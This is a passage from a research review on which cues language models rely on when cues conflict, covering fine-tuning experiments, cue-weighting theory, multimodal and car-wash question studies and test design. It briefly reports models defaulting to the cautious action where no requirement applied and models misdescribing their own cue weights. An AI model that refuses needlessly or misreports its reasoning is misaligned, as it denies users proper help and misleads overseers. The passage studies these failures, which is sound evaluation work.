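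OLMo 2 and Apertus learned to handle negation at different token positions. In OLMo 2, copying the fine-tuned model's layer 12 states for the statement into the base model transferred 82% of the improvement, so fine-tuning had changed how the model encoded the statement. In Apertus, the same procedure never transferred more than 23%, and most of the change was at the positions after the statement.

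Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data of both models to learn why post-training had helped with one judgment and harmed the other. The search found thousands of requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. To test whether training labels can set the direction of the readout, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 authorship judgments of German news articles. The labels for these judgments were correct in one version, followed a stereotype that formal texts come from AI in another, and were random in a third. The table gives d′ for the answers.

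| Test texts | No authorship judgments | Correct labels | Stereotyped labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New articles like those in training | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 |

Correct labels greatly improved the answers on news and textbook summaries, including texts by AI models that had not written any of the training articles. On the chats, the same labels made the answers worse than chance. A probe could still separate AI chats from human ones about as well as in the base model, with a d′ of 1.32 compared with 1.42. The model had learned to rely on signs that distinguish AI news from human news, and in chat messages these signs suggest the wrong answer.

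Laubrock checked this explanation on individual messages. A probe trained on news articles in the base model also ranked the chats the wrong way around. Its scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, and at 0.04 with those of the models trained on random ones. Classifiers that used only words or letter sequences from the same articles matched the answers less well, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.43. So fine-tuning probably taught the models to use a signal that the base model already contained.

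The experiment shows that a small set of labels can determine how a model uses its internal information. It does not explain why ordinary post-training made authorship judgments worse. Fine-tuning on the 20,000 conversations alone did not reproduce that decline, perhaps because it used only 2% of the original conversations and changed the model less.

### Predicting behavior on new data

Probes and patching can help predict how a model will behave after a distribution shift, but each gives incomplete evidence. A probe is a trained classifier, so it can learn a coarse cue. The news probe was excellent on news but worse than chance on chats. A high probe score therefore shows that the information is available in the kind of data the researchers tested, but not that the same signal will be valid on other data or that the model will use it.

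Patching can show that a signal affects the answer, but it can't show which of two mechanisms the model used if both would give the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues could separate three mechanisms because they constructed prompts in which each led to a different item. They needed to have all three in mind beforehand, just as constructing conflict cases requires knowing which cues to separate.

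Inserting states can also create conditions that never occur in normal use. When Laubrock inserted the fine-tuned Apertus model's states after the text into the base model at layer 12, d′ fell from 0.43 to −0.48. The fine-tuned model scored −0.04 on its own, so the combination did worse than either model. A weak effect can also be misleading. In Nikankin and colleagues' experiments, the model often still solved a problem without one type of heuristic because other heuristics supported the same answer.

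A mechanism becomes more useful for prediction when researchers test it on data unlike the data they found it in. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did this by adding filler text, and learned roughly when the mixture of mechanisms begins to change. Laubrock also made a specific prediction and tested it on individual chat messages, but already knew that the models ranked the chats the wrong way around.

A close fit on ordinary text is weaker evidence of how a model works internally. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found that three simple measures explain up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters give to words. The measures are how common a word is, how often it follows the words just before it, and how close its meaning is to the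 rest of the context. In ordinary sentences, a more precise understanding of the text would often favor the same words, so the 98% figure doesn't establish that the models use only these heuristics. Similarly, when cues are correlated, a judge with the wrong weights can still match the truth closely and have a high G.

Some mechanisms may be inactive in the data that researchers examine. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained transformers on parentheses, and some of the models classified unfamiliar strings by a rule that they could not have been using on ordinary ones. Patching those models on ordinary strings could have correctly explained how they classified those strings and still missed the rule they used on unfamiliar ones.

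## Which cues released models follow when cues conflict

Researchers can also test a released model by giving it cases where the cues conflict. Its answers show which cue it followed, but whether it should have followed that cue depends on how reliable each cue was. Researchers therefore need a standard for combining cues well to judge the answers.

### Weighting cues by reliability

The usual standard comes from research on perception. Suppose two cues each give an estimate of the same quantity, such as the height of an object. Both are right on average, and their errors are independent, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. An average that gives the first cue a weight of w and the second a weight of 1 − w has an error variance of

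w² × σ₁² + (1 − w)² × σ₂².

This is smallest when

w = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²),

so each cue's weight should be proportional to the inverse of its variance. If the noise of the two cues is 1 and 2, their inverse variances are 1 and 0.25, and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If the first cue's noise rises to 4, its inverse variance falls to 0.0625, and the weights reverse.

| Noise of the cues | Weights used | Error variance |
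|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 and 2 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 4 and 2 | 0.8 and 0.2, as before | 10.4 |
| 4 and 2 | Second cue only | 4.0 |

Falling back on the second cue when the first becomes noisy is the correct response here. Ernst (2006) lists the ability to substitute one cue for another as a main advantage of redundant information. The harm comes from misjudging how reliable the cues are. A judge who keeps the old weights has more than three times the error variance of one who adjusts them, and would do better to ignore the first cue.

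Ernst and Banks (2002) tested the rule on four people who judged the height of a ridge by sight, by touch or by both. They could detect differences of about 8.5% of the height by touch alone. The smallest difference they could detect by sight alone rose from 4% to 20% as the researchers added noise to the image. The rule therefore predicts that the weight on vision should fall from about 0.82 to 0.15, and the participants' weights were close to the predictions. The noise changed randomly from trial to trial, so people must have set their weights within the one second that each ridge was present. But in a preregistered study with 36 people, *Integration of audiovisual spatial signals is not consistent with maximum likelihood estimation*, Meijer, Veselič and colleagues (2019) found that people gave vision more weight than the rule prescribes when they combined sight and sound to locate something.

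The rule also depends on whether the cues' errors are correlated. *Correctly establishing evidence for cue combination via gains in sensory precision* notes that researchers usually assume they are not, which may be wrong. If two cues have errors with standard deviations of 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the noisier cue is zero. A model that ignores a cue may therefore be weighting its cues correctly.

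A larger problem for trained models is that the rule accounts for noise but not systematic error. Suppose the first cue starts reading 3 units too high while its noise stays at 1. The rule still gives it a weight of 0.8, so the average squared error is 0.8 + (0.8 × 3)² = 6.56, compared with 4.0 for the second cue alone. Coarse cues often fail this way after a distribution shift, as the flush does at the gym.

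### Text against images

*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) tested nine models that accept both text and images on estimation tasks, such as locating a marker on a line from a text version, an image or both. It also checked whether the models relied more on their expectation of typical values when the image was blurred. More accurate models generally showed more signs of this adjustment. But GPT-5 Mini answered perfectly from text and still made poor use of the images, so accuracy with one cue didn't predict how well a model would combine it with another.

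Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, varied the reliability of both an image cue and a text cue. Six models estimated the position of a marker on a ruled line. The image showed the marker as a blob, at six levels of blur and noise. A sentence gave the position at six levels of precision, from an exact value to a range covering half the line. In the conflict cases, the two cues differed by 5% or 10% of the line's length.

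To calculate the ideal weights, Xie and Alanwar measured each model's errors with each cue alone. They then compared the ideal and actual weights on the image across all 36 combinations. A slope of 1 in the table means a model adjusted its weight as much as the ideal observer did.

| Model | Slope, all positions in the interval equally likely | Slope, positions near the middle more likely |
|---|---|---|
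| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.11 | 0.23 |

All six models gave the image more weight when the ideal weight was higher, but most adjusted too little. Their average weight on the image ranged from 0.01 to 0.49, while the ideal ranged from 0.15 to 0.54. How far they fell short depends on how one reads the sentence. The reading used in the first column fits the wording better, since "between 0.2 and 0.4" gives no reason to favor 0.3 over other values in that range. Under the other reading, two of the models look almost ideal.

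These averages also don't show how the models reached their answers. Between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the stated interval. A weight of 0.3 on the image can therefore mean that a model copied the text on most trials and read the image on the others. Switching between cues in this way is less accurate than averaging them. If both cues have an error variance of 1, averaging them with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gives an error variance of 0.58. Using the text on 70% of trials and the image on 30% gives 1.0, the same as using a single cue throughout.

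Some errors favored the image over the text. When the image was clean, Qwen3-VL-32B put 70% of its weight on it even though the sentence gave the exact position. When Xie and Alanwar removed the ruler, which made the image hard to read, five of the models gave the image average weights of at most 7%. The ideal weights were also low, at 2% to 20%.

### Strong evidence or a heavy weight

A model that follows the text when it conflicts with an image may give text too much weight, or the text may contain stronger evidence. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, separated these explanations using 2,765 questions, each with a passage and an image that supported different answers, such as a passage describing a gray sky and a photograph of a blue one. They used six levels of blur for the image and replaced words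 in the passage with random ones at six levels, from none of the words to all of them.

They measured a model's preference in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of the text's answer divided by that of the image's answer. Each model also answered with the question alone, with only the passage and with only the image. The amount by which a cue shifts the log-odds on its own is the evidence it provides, which is negative if it favors the image's answer. Their formula for the preference with both cues present is

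log-odds = β_T × text evidence + β_V × image evidence + preference without either cue.

An unbiased observer who treats the cues as independent would give text and image equal weights, β_T = β_V = 1. Suppose the text provides evidence of 3 in log-odds and the image −1.5, and the model has no prior preference. If the model's weights are 0.6 on text and 1 on the image, the combined log-odds are 1.8 − 1.5 = 0.3, so it chooses the text's answer with a probability of 57% even though it gives the image more weight.

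Barua and colleagues found this pattern in real models. The table gives the range across three sets of questions, which cover documents, everyday photographs and real-world scenes.

| Model | Weight on text divided by weight on image | Text evidence divided by image evidence, clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.06–1.45 | 1.36–2.66 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.96–1.27 | 1.41–3.77 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.56–0.68 | 1.44–2.88 |
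| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.56–0.65 | 1.86–3.07 |

Text provided stronger evidence than images for every model on every set, which is unsurprising because the passage states its answer and the image needs interpretation. Two of the models gave images considerably more weight, which partly or fully offset text's advantage. Much of what earlier researchers called models' "blind faith in text" may have been a reasonable response to clearer evidence.

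Barua and colleagues fitted the formula's two weights to cases in which at most one cue was degraded, then used it to predict new cases in which both were. The predictions explained 80% to 86% of the variation in three models' preferences and 69% in Gemma3's. A rule that follows whichever cue is more decisive on its own explained 22 to 35 percentage points less. The weights also changed little when the researchers blacked out parts of the image or made the passage less relevant.

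This need not contradict the copying that Xie and Alanwar observed, because the two studies measured different things. In Barua and colleagues' study, a model can blend the evidence in the probabilities it assigns to "gray" and "blue", but it has to answer with one of them. On Xie and Alanwar's number line, models could give an intermediate answer but often copied the text. Barua and colleagues' conflicts also have no correct answer, so their results can't show whether a model's bias makes it less accurate.

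### What models fall back on

When both cues are weak, a model has to rely on what it already expects. Xie and Alanwar studied this by recoloring objects in photographs, such as making a banana purple. They asked for the color of "the banana" or of "the object" while gradually removing color from the whole picture. The models named the color shown in 64% to 79% of the clean images. Using the word "banana" lowered the probability of naming that color by 0.04 to 0.09, presumably because the word suggests yellow. In five of the six models, the word's relative effect grew as the color faded. A good judge would also give the word more weight as the color faded, though the researchers could not establish the ideal amount.

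Earlier language models also fell back in a fairly regular pattern when their knowledge ran out. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked models for more facts than existed, such as 25 colors in the Olympic rings. Small models mostly repeated themselves. Larger models, models with more training and most models trained to follow instructions repeated less and invented more. Within a single response, a model typically gave correct facts first, then invented ones, and finally repeated itself, the reverse of the trend across models.

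The demand for 25 items did not fully explain the inventions. When Ivgi and colleagues left out the number, larger models in the Pythia family still repeated fewer facts than smaller ones (9.7 versus 16.4) and invented more (6.2 versus 2.9). Choosing words more randomly also replaced some repetitions with inventions. Telling models to list only facts they were sure of often failed, and nearly all the instruction-tuned models then invented even more.

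An invented color has the right form for the list, so these inventions can be seen as reliance on a coarse cue, what a plausible answer looks like. Unlike a repetition, an invented color is hard for a user to notice. The specific rates in this study are out of date, because the models are several generations old and the newest of them, Llama 3, already stopped or changed the subject more often.

### Recognizing the better source without following it

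A model might ignore a precise cue because it cannot identify it, or it might identify the cue and still not use it. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested these possibilities separately in 500 fictional scenarios with 13 models, each of which answered 24,000 requests. In the central test, two sources disagree about a fact, such as where something is. One source was correct in seven of its eight earlier reports, and the other in four of eight. The researchers ask the model, in separate requests, which source has the better record and which claim the evidence supports. They then swap the two records and leave everything else the same.

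Zhang and colleagues did not specify which claim a model should choose, but probability gives a benchmark. If the records reflect the sources' true reliability, the sources err independently, and the two claims start out equally likely, then the better source's claim is seven times as likely to be true (7/8 × 1/2 against 1/8 × 1/2). A model that always picks the likelier claim would change its choice with every swap, an effect of 100 percentage points. A model that picks each claim with a probability equal to its chance of being true would show an effect of 75 points.

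The table covers the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios and the eight models that recognized the better source at least 98% of the time. The figures outside the first column are percentage-point changes in how often a model chose a claim.

| Model | Recognized the better source | Records swapped | Separate rather than shared evidence | Later event | Report placed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
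| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 44.2 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 | 5.2 | 69.5 | −28.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 | −0.2 |

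Qwen3.8-27B almost always identified the better source, but it never changed its choice when the records were swapped. GPT-6 Sol changed its choice every time. The prompt contained the decisive information, unlike the question of whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, which doesn't mention that the car has to be there. In Laubrock's terms, the Qwen models' weakness looks more like a failure to use information (readout) than a failure to represent it (encoding).

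The recognition score overstates what the Qwen models could do. When both sources had equally good records, Qwen3.8-27B noticed this at most 3% of the time, while GPT-6 Sol did so 99% of the time. In a further test, Qwen3.8-27B stated both sources' records correctly in only 36% of cases. It could rank two different records without fully understanding them. The other five models recognized the better source less often, and the two smallest frequently failed to give a valid answer.

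The models also relied on cues that a good judge would ignore. Qwen3.5-27B chose a claim 44 points less often when its report came first in the text, so it favored the claim it had read last. Zhang and colleagues varied the timing of the events separately, so timing doesn't explain this preference. The model did better at telling independent evidence from repetition. Repeating a report changed its choices by 2 points, having another person pass on the same report changed them by 6, and adding a report based on a separate observation changed them by 59.

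No model had a fixed weight for each cue. In GPT-6 Sol, separate evidence had an effect of 42 points in the design that isolated it, but almost no effect in the design that also varied the sources' records. The records moved the model's choices by 94 points in that design, so perhaps they left little room for the evidence to affect them. That would fit a rule like take-the-best, which uses further cues only when the top one doesn't decide the choice.

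When Zhang and colleagues added a trusted record that settled the question, all eight models in the table answered correctly at least 96% of the time. An ordinary test with clear answers would therefore have shown little difference between models that weigh disputed evidence very differently.

### Changing the weights through the prompt

Zhang and colleagues then tried to make three of the Qwen models use the sources' records by adding material to the prompt that contained no new evidence. The table gives the effect of swapping the records and the size of the text-order effect, in percentage points over all 500 scenarios.

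| Added to the prompt | Qwen3.5-27B: records | Qwen3.5-27B: text order | Qwen3.6-27B: records | Qwen3.6-27B: text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 41.8 | 4.6 | 26.7 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.2 | 16.0 | 0.8 | 11.7 |
| Relevant facts, restated | 25.6 | 6.6 | 13.6 | 3.3 |
| The same facts, organized by source | 25.2 | 2.1 | 17.8 | 2.2 |
| Organized facts and a rule for weighing evidence | 64.4 | 1.7 | 65.0 | 1.4 |

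Restating facts already in the prompt made the models use them more, and giving the models a general rule for weighing evidence helped even more. Organizing the facts by source made little difference to how much weight the models gave the records. The two models evidently had the information and some ability to use it, but did not use it by default.

Adding irrelevant text alone removed more than half of the text-order effect, so some of the models' reliance on order depended on the layout of the original prompt. A tester who tried only one layout could easily have mistaken that reliance for a stable trait.

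In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, by contrast, swapping the records never changed choices by more than 0.6 points, whatever the prompt contained. But the rule made the model more sensitive to whether two reports came from separate observations, raising that effect from 36 to 58 points. All three models stayed at 100% accuracy on the questions that a trusted record settled, so an accuracy score would not have shown these large changes in cue weights. The experiment covers only one family of models, and the researchers wrote the scenarios themselves.

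### Comparing models with a court and a bank

In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) used the lens model to compare language models' cue weights with those of an organization, the European Court of Human Rights. They used 1,000 fair-trial cases and described each by 45 yes-or-no features, such as whether there was a delay or a problem with legal counsel. The court had found a violation in half of them. They fitted one regression to the court's decisions and another to each model's, then measured the cosine similarity between the court's weights and each model's. Cosine similarity is 1 when the weights are proportional, 0 when they are unrelated and negative when they tend to point in opposite directions.

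Cosine similarity compares weights, whereas the lens model's G compares predictions. For the judge who should rely only on cue 1 but gives the cues weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the cosine is 0.24 however strongly the cues correlate, so it shows that the weights are wrong even when G is high. But calculating the cosine requires an estimate of each weight, which is hard to get when cues are correlated.

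Across ten models, the similarity between a model's weights and the court's ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. More similar models predicted the court's decisions more accurately, with a correlation of 0.85. This is partly expected, since the weights come from the same decisions that the models had to predict. Describing the court's weights in the prompt raised the similarity of GPT-5.4-nano by 0.91 and that of Claude Haiku 4.5 by 0.68. Telling models how their own weights differed and asking them to correct themselves was less reliable. It helped Claude Haiku 4.5 but lowered the similarity of Grok 4.1 Fast, which had started close to the court, by 0.35.

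The results were very different for 1,000 historical German credit decisions. The similarity between five models and the bank ranged from −0.25 to 0.06. In a sample with equal numbers of good and bad risks, the models matched 44% to 54% of the decisions, while a regression matched 71.5%. Models with similar accuracy again behaved differently. DeepSeek-v3.2 rated 5.5% of the applicants as good risks, and GPT-5.4-mini rated 68% as good risks.

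Describing the bank's weights had little effect on the models' overall similarity to the bank, but it changed their weights on some cues. Their average weight on the applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35, and their average weight on the loan's duration rose from 0.06 to 0.18. The weight on being a foreign worker fell in four of the five models, although the bank had used that cue. The weight on personal status and sex hardly changed. Weller and Barkett suggest that the models may have resisted discriminatory cues, but acknowledge that the models may just be bad at the task. Matching the bank more closely would not necessarily have been better, because a cue can predict past decisions well and still be one that a lender should not use.

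The models did not accurately describe how much weight they gave each cue. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of the cases, but its decisions relied on it much less.

### Alternative explanations for a cue

A flushed face is weaker evidence of fever if the person has just been running. Psychologists call this *explaining away*. When an effect has two possible causes, learning that one is present should make the other less likely. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared more than 20 language models with 48 students on 11 questions about two independent causes of one effect. When the students learned that one cause was present, they lowered the probability of the other by only about 0.1. Most models lowered it much more.

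The models were not necessarily more accurate, because the questions gave no probabilities and had no single right answer. Suppose 10% of people have a fever, and fever and exercise each always cause a flush. If nothing else causes a flush, a flushed person who hasn't exercised must have a fever. For a flushed person who has exercised, the probability of fever is 0.1, a drop of 0.9. If unmentioned causes also make 20% of people flush, the probability without exercise is only 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.36, and the drop is 0.26.

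Weak explaining away can therefore reflect a reasonable allowance for causes that nobody mentioned. Dettki and colleagues fitted such a formula to the answers and found that people allowed more for unmentioned causes than most models did. But this allowance cannot justify the students' treating one cause as evidence for the other before they knew whether the effect had occurred, since the instructions said that the causes were independent. Most models avoided this mistake.

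The models seem able to discount a coarse cue when the prompt gives another explanation. They tend to treat the causes stated in the prompt as complete, which could be a weakness in real use, where prompts often omit the reason a cue has become misleading. Irrelevant text also weakened explaining away (discounting one cause when another is known) in many models, though step-by-step reasoning largely restored it.

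### Weights in prompts and cues in training

Most of these studies measure how models weigh cues in a prompt, so they may be weak evidence about what happens when cues agree in training and later separate. Nobody outside the companies knows how often reliable sources and recent reports supported the same answer in the training data of GPT-6 Sol or Qwen3.8-27B. Adding one rule to the prompt also changed the two larger Qwen models' reliance on source records by 39 and 47 points. The original figures therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model, whereas the fever model uses the same weights for every patient.

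The prompt studies can show that a model underuses a precise cue, but they can't show that a high match rate in training caused this. They are still useful for predicting behavior, as long as the test prompt resembles the one used in practice.

Xie and Alanwar's robot experiments come closer to the original question because the training tasks are known. The researchers tested control models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, on three sets of simulated tasks. In one set, the same scene allowed ten different tasks, so only the instruction identified the right one. In another, each task had its own arrangement of objects, so the layout was enough to identify the task without the instruction. The researchers then kept the scene the same but replaced the instruction with one for another task that was possible there.

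When only the instruction identified the task during training, OpenVLA-OFT carried out the new instruction 97% of the time. When the layout also identified the task, the model carried out the new instruction at most 1% of the time and almost always performed the task it had learned for that scene. A single version trained on all the sets behaved similarly. These results are consistent with the idea that training on agreeing cues taught the model to ignore the instruction.

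A different model, π0.5, followed instructions equally often in the first set. In the second, it did the newly instructed task in 28% of trials, the scene's usual task in 30%, and neither in the other 42%. It had kept some weight on both cues, so it often finished neither task when they conflicted. The same kind of redundancy had led the first model to drop one cue, but π0.5 kept both.

Xie and Alanwar also tried to create a shortcut. For the tasks that only the instruction had identified, they painted a square in the corner of every training image, using a different color for each task, so the square had a match rate of 100%. After 15,005 training steps, the model still followed a conflicting instruction 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a model that had never seen the squares. When the instruction was unreadable, the model trained with the squares completed the task that the square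 indicated only 7% to 8% of the time, so it had hardly learned the cue.

Xie and Alanwar attribute this to the base model's existing ability to use instructions, which were enough to fit the new data. This resembles gradient starvation, except that the cue the model already used kept it from learning the coarse one. The result comes from one model and a fine-tuning method that changes relatively little of it, so longer or more extensive training might have had a different outcome. But it shows that a coarse cue can be right in every new training example and still have almost no influence if the model starts with a cue that works.

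## How tests can reveal which cue a model relies on

Xie and Alanwar's robot model hardly learned to use a colored square as a cue, even though the square indicated the correct answer in every new training example. A developer therefore can't tell from the training data alone how much a model relies on each cue. Finding out requires testing the trained model, and an ordinary accuracy test is poorly suited to this.

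### Why ordinary accuracy hides the problem

Suppose a model is always right when the precise and coarse cues agree. Then

error = share of conflict cases × rate at which the coarse cue wins them.

A model that follows the coarse cue in 90% of conflicts has an error rate of 0.9% when the cues conflict on 1% of inputs, and 45% when they conflict on half.

A random test of 1,000 items from the first setting contains about ten conflict cases. If the model follows the coarse cue in nine of them, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 60% to 98%, and the predicted error in the second setting ranges from 30% to 49%. If there are 100 conflict cases and the model follows the coarse cue in 90, the predicted range narrows to between 41% and 47%. A tester would need about 10,000 random items to find that many, so it is usually easier to construct conflict cases.

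The formula also assumes that the conflict cases in the test resemble those the model meets in use. The weighted fever model, for example, gets every conflict case in its training data right but gets 40% of those at the gym wrong. The tester therefore needs to know how the rate changes with the strength of the cues.

### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. The short distance favors walking, but the car has to be there. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. Opper AI's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* found that only five models answered correctly every time. Of 10,000 human respondents, 71.5% correctly chose to drive.

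*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the mistake to the explicit number in the question. *The Model Says Walk* tests this kind of explanation by varying the distance. The researchers used seven models with public weights, which let them read exact probabilities, and calculated

score = log(probability of "walk") − log(probability of "drive").

A positive score favors walking. The researchers tried 14 distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers in both the car-wash question and a control question about going out for coffee.

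If a model treated the need for the car as decisive, its car-wash score would be negative at every distance. If it treated the need as one consideration among others, the score would fall with distance as it does for coffee, but from a lower starting point. All seven models fit the second description better. The correlation between a model's car-wash and coffee curves was between 0.80 and 0.97.

| Model | Score for coffee, 10 m | Score for car wash, 10 m | Average difference over all distances | Shortest tested distance at which it would drive to the car wash |
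|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.7 | 12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8 | 5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 6.1 | 2.4 | −2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.6 | 2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

Accuracy on the original question doesn't show how much weight a model gives to the need for the car. GPT-OSS-120B was the only model that preferred driving in all six phrasings, yet the need for the car affected its score about as much as it affected that of Qwen3.5-27B, which always preferred walking. GPT-OSS-120B was right because it only slightly favored walking, even to get coffee 10 meters away. Qwen3-4B responded most strongly to the need for the car, but its preference for walking short distances was even stronger.

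Even when the correlation is high, the requirement can lower the score by different amounts at different distances. For Qwen3-8B, the difference is 8.8 at 10 meters, nearly twice its average, so the effects of the two cues don't simply add. The scores also describe immediate answers, since the models wrote no reasoning before the researchers measured the probabilities.

In a broader test, 14 models wrote free answers to 142 questions with an unstated requirement. Their average accuracy was 61.5% when an object had to be present at the destination, as the car must be at the car wash, and between 82% and 93% for other kinds of requirement, such as opening hours. GPT-OSS-120B got 31.7% of the presence questions right, so its success with the car wash did not carry over to similar cases. In 19 scenarios that came in three versions, average accuracy rose from 70% when the misleading cue was strong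 to 76% when it was medium and 84% when it was weak.

### Scoring questions in pairs

A model may answer "drive" because the car has to be there, or because it gives that answer to any question about a car wash. A second question can distinguish the two, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. Let p_A be the probability that the model chooses the action the requirement calls for when the requirement applies, and p_R the probability that it chooses the same action when the requirement has been removed. *Selectivity* is the difference:

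S = p_A − p_R.

A model that always says "drive" has a selectivity of 0, although it gets every question with the requirement right. Its accuracy over both versions is 50%. In general, this paired accuracy is ½ × (p_A + 1 − p_R), and subtracting it from p_A gives

p_A − paired accuracy = ½ × (p_R − (1 − p_A)).

A test that uses only questions with the requirement therefore overstates a model's accuracy if the model applies the requirement when it is absent more often than it misses the requirement when it is present.

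*The Model Says Walk* measures both errors with CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs of questions that differ by one small edit. For example, changing a couch to a lamp removes the difficulty of carrying the object. Five people judged each version. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on the best action in each version and the edit reversed that action. Ten models then answered every question seven times.

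| | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |

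All ten models more often applied a requirement that was absent than missed one that was present. Claude Opus 4.6 came first on the questions with a requirement, but fourth on the pairs. In 19 scenarios it usually chose the more cautious action in both versions. These errors suggest it relied on a different coarse cue, such as the mention of a car wash or a general preference for the safe option. The human figures are somewhat too favorable, because the researchers used the same ratings to select the questions.

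Paired accuracy gives both versions equal weight, which real use may not. If the requirement applies in a share a of cases, the error is

a × (1 − p_A) + (1 − a) × p_R.

GPT-5.4 makes fewer errors than GPT-OSS-120B when 90% of cases have the requirement (11% compared with 14%), but more when only 10% have it (28% compared with 23%). Their error rates are equal at about 60%, so choosing between them requires an estimate of how often the requirement applies.

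Questions about presence requirements were again the hardest. GPT-5.4 chose the right action in 47% of its answers to them, compared with 100% for every other type. On average, models answered "drive" only 46% of the time when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car.

When Opper AI put the original question to four newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, all of them correctly chose to drive. But the question has no paired version, so we can't tell from this result whether they would also drive 50 meters to buy a gift card.

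### Prompts and graders that mislead the tester

One-sided tests can also make a bad remedy look good. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the conditions for reaching its goal before answering raised its score on a set of 500 unpaired prompts from 65.8% to 74.8%. On CORE-100, the same instruction hardly changed p_A but raised p_R by 0.049, which made the model less selective. Of the 12 combinations of prompt and model that the researchers specified in advance, only one improved selectivity by more than chance could explain, with a gain of 0.041.

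Another instruction was to imagine that the most obvious resource or place in the question was unavailable. With this instruction, DeepSeek R1 applied many requirements that didn't exist, which lowered its selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53. Its accuracy on questions with a real requirement changed by only 0.003, so a test with only those questions would not have detected the problem.

The text around a prompt also matters. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving to the car wash in all 100 trials with a short prompt that structured its reasoning. With the same instructions inside two versions of a longer prompt from a commercial product, it recommended driving in none of 20 trials and six of 20. Only two of those six answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, and five other answers mentioned this without recommending driving.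 The study used only the original question, so even the perfect score may partly reflect a general shift toward driving.

Automatic graders can share the bias that a test is meant to detect. *The Model Says Walk* reports a check in which GPT-5.4 graded 480 answers whose correctness was already known. When the grading instructions described the hidden requirement, GPT-5.4 enforced it even on the edited questions, where it no longer applied, and marked 95 of 96 correct answers to them wrong. When the instructions contained only the question, the correct answer and the response, it graded all 480 correctly. Testers can avoid the problem by grading each version of a question without mentioning the other, or by having models choose between labeled options that a simple program can read.

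### A test procedure

These results suggest a procedure for testing any model with known candidate cues:

1. List the cues that could lead to the right answer, including ones that come from how somebody collected the data.
2. Measure each cue's validity and its correlation with the others in the training data, and count the conflict cases.
3. Build conflict cases in both directions, and *suppression items*, which remove one cue and leave the others.
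4. Vary the strength of each cue and record where the answer switches.
5. Repeat the test on several training runs. For a released model, repeat it with different phrasings and layouts.
6. Predict the error for a stated mix of cases, then check the prediction on a sample from actual use.

In the fever clinic, the second step would show how rare conflict cases are in the training data. Their rarity is a warning, but it doesn't reveal which rule the model learned.

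For the third and fourth steps, a tester could edit the photographs to show a range of temperatures on the display, each with both a flushed face and a pale one. The table shows what the four rules from the clinic would do, assuming that a blank display adds nothing to the weighted score.

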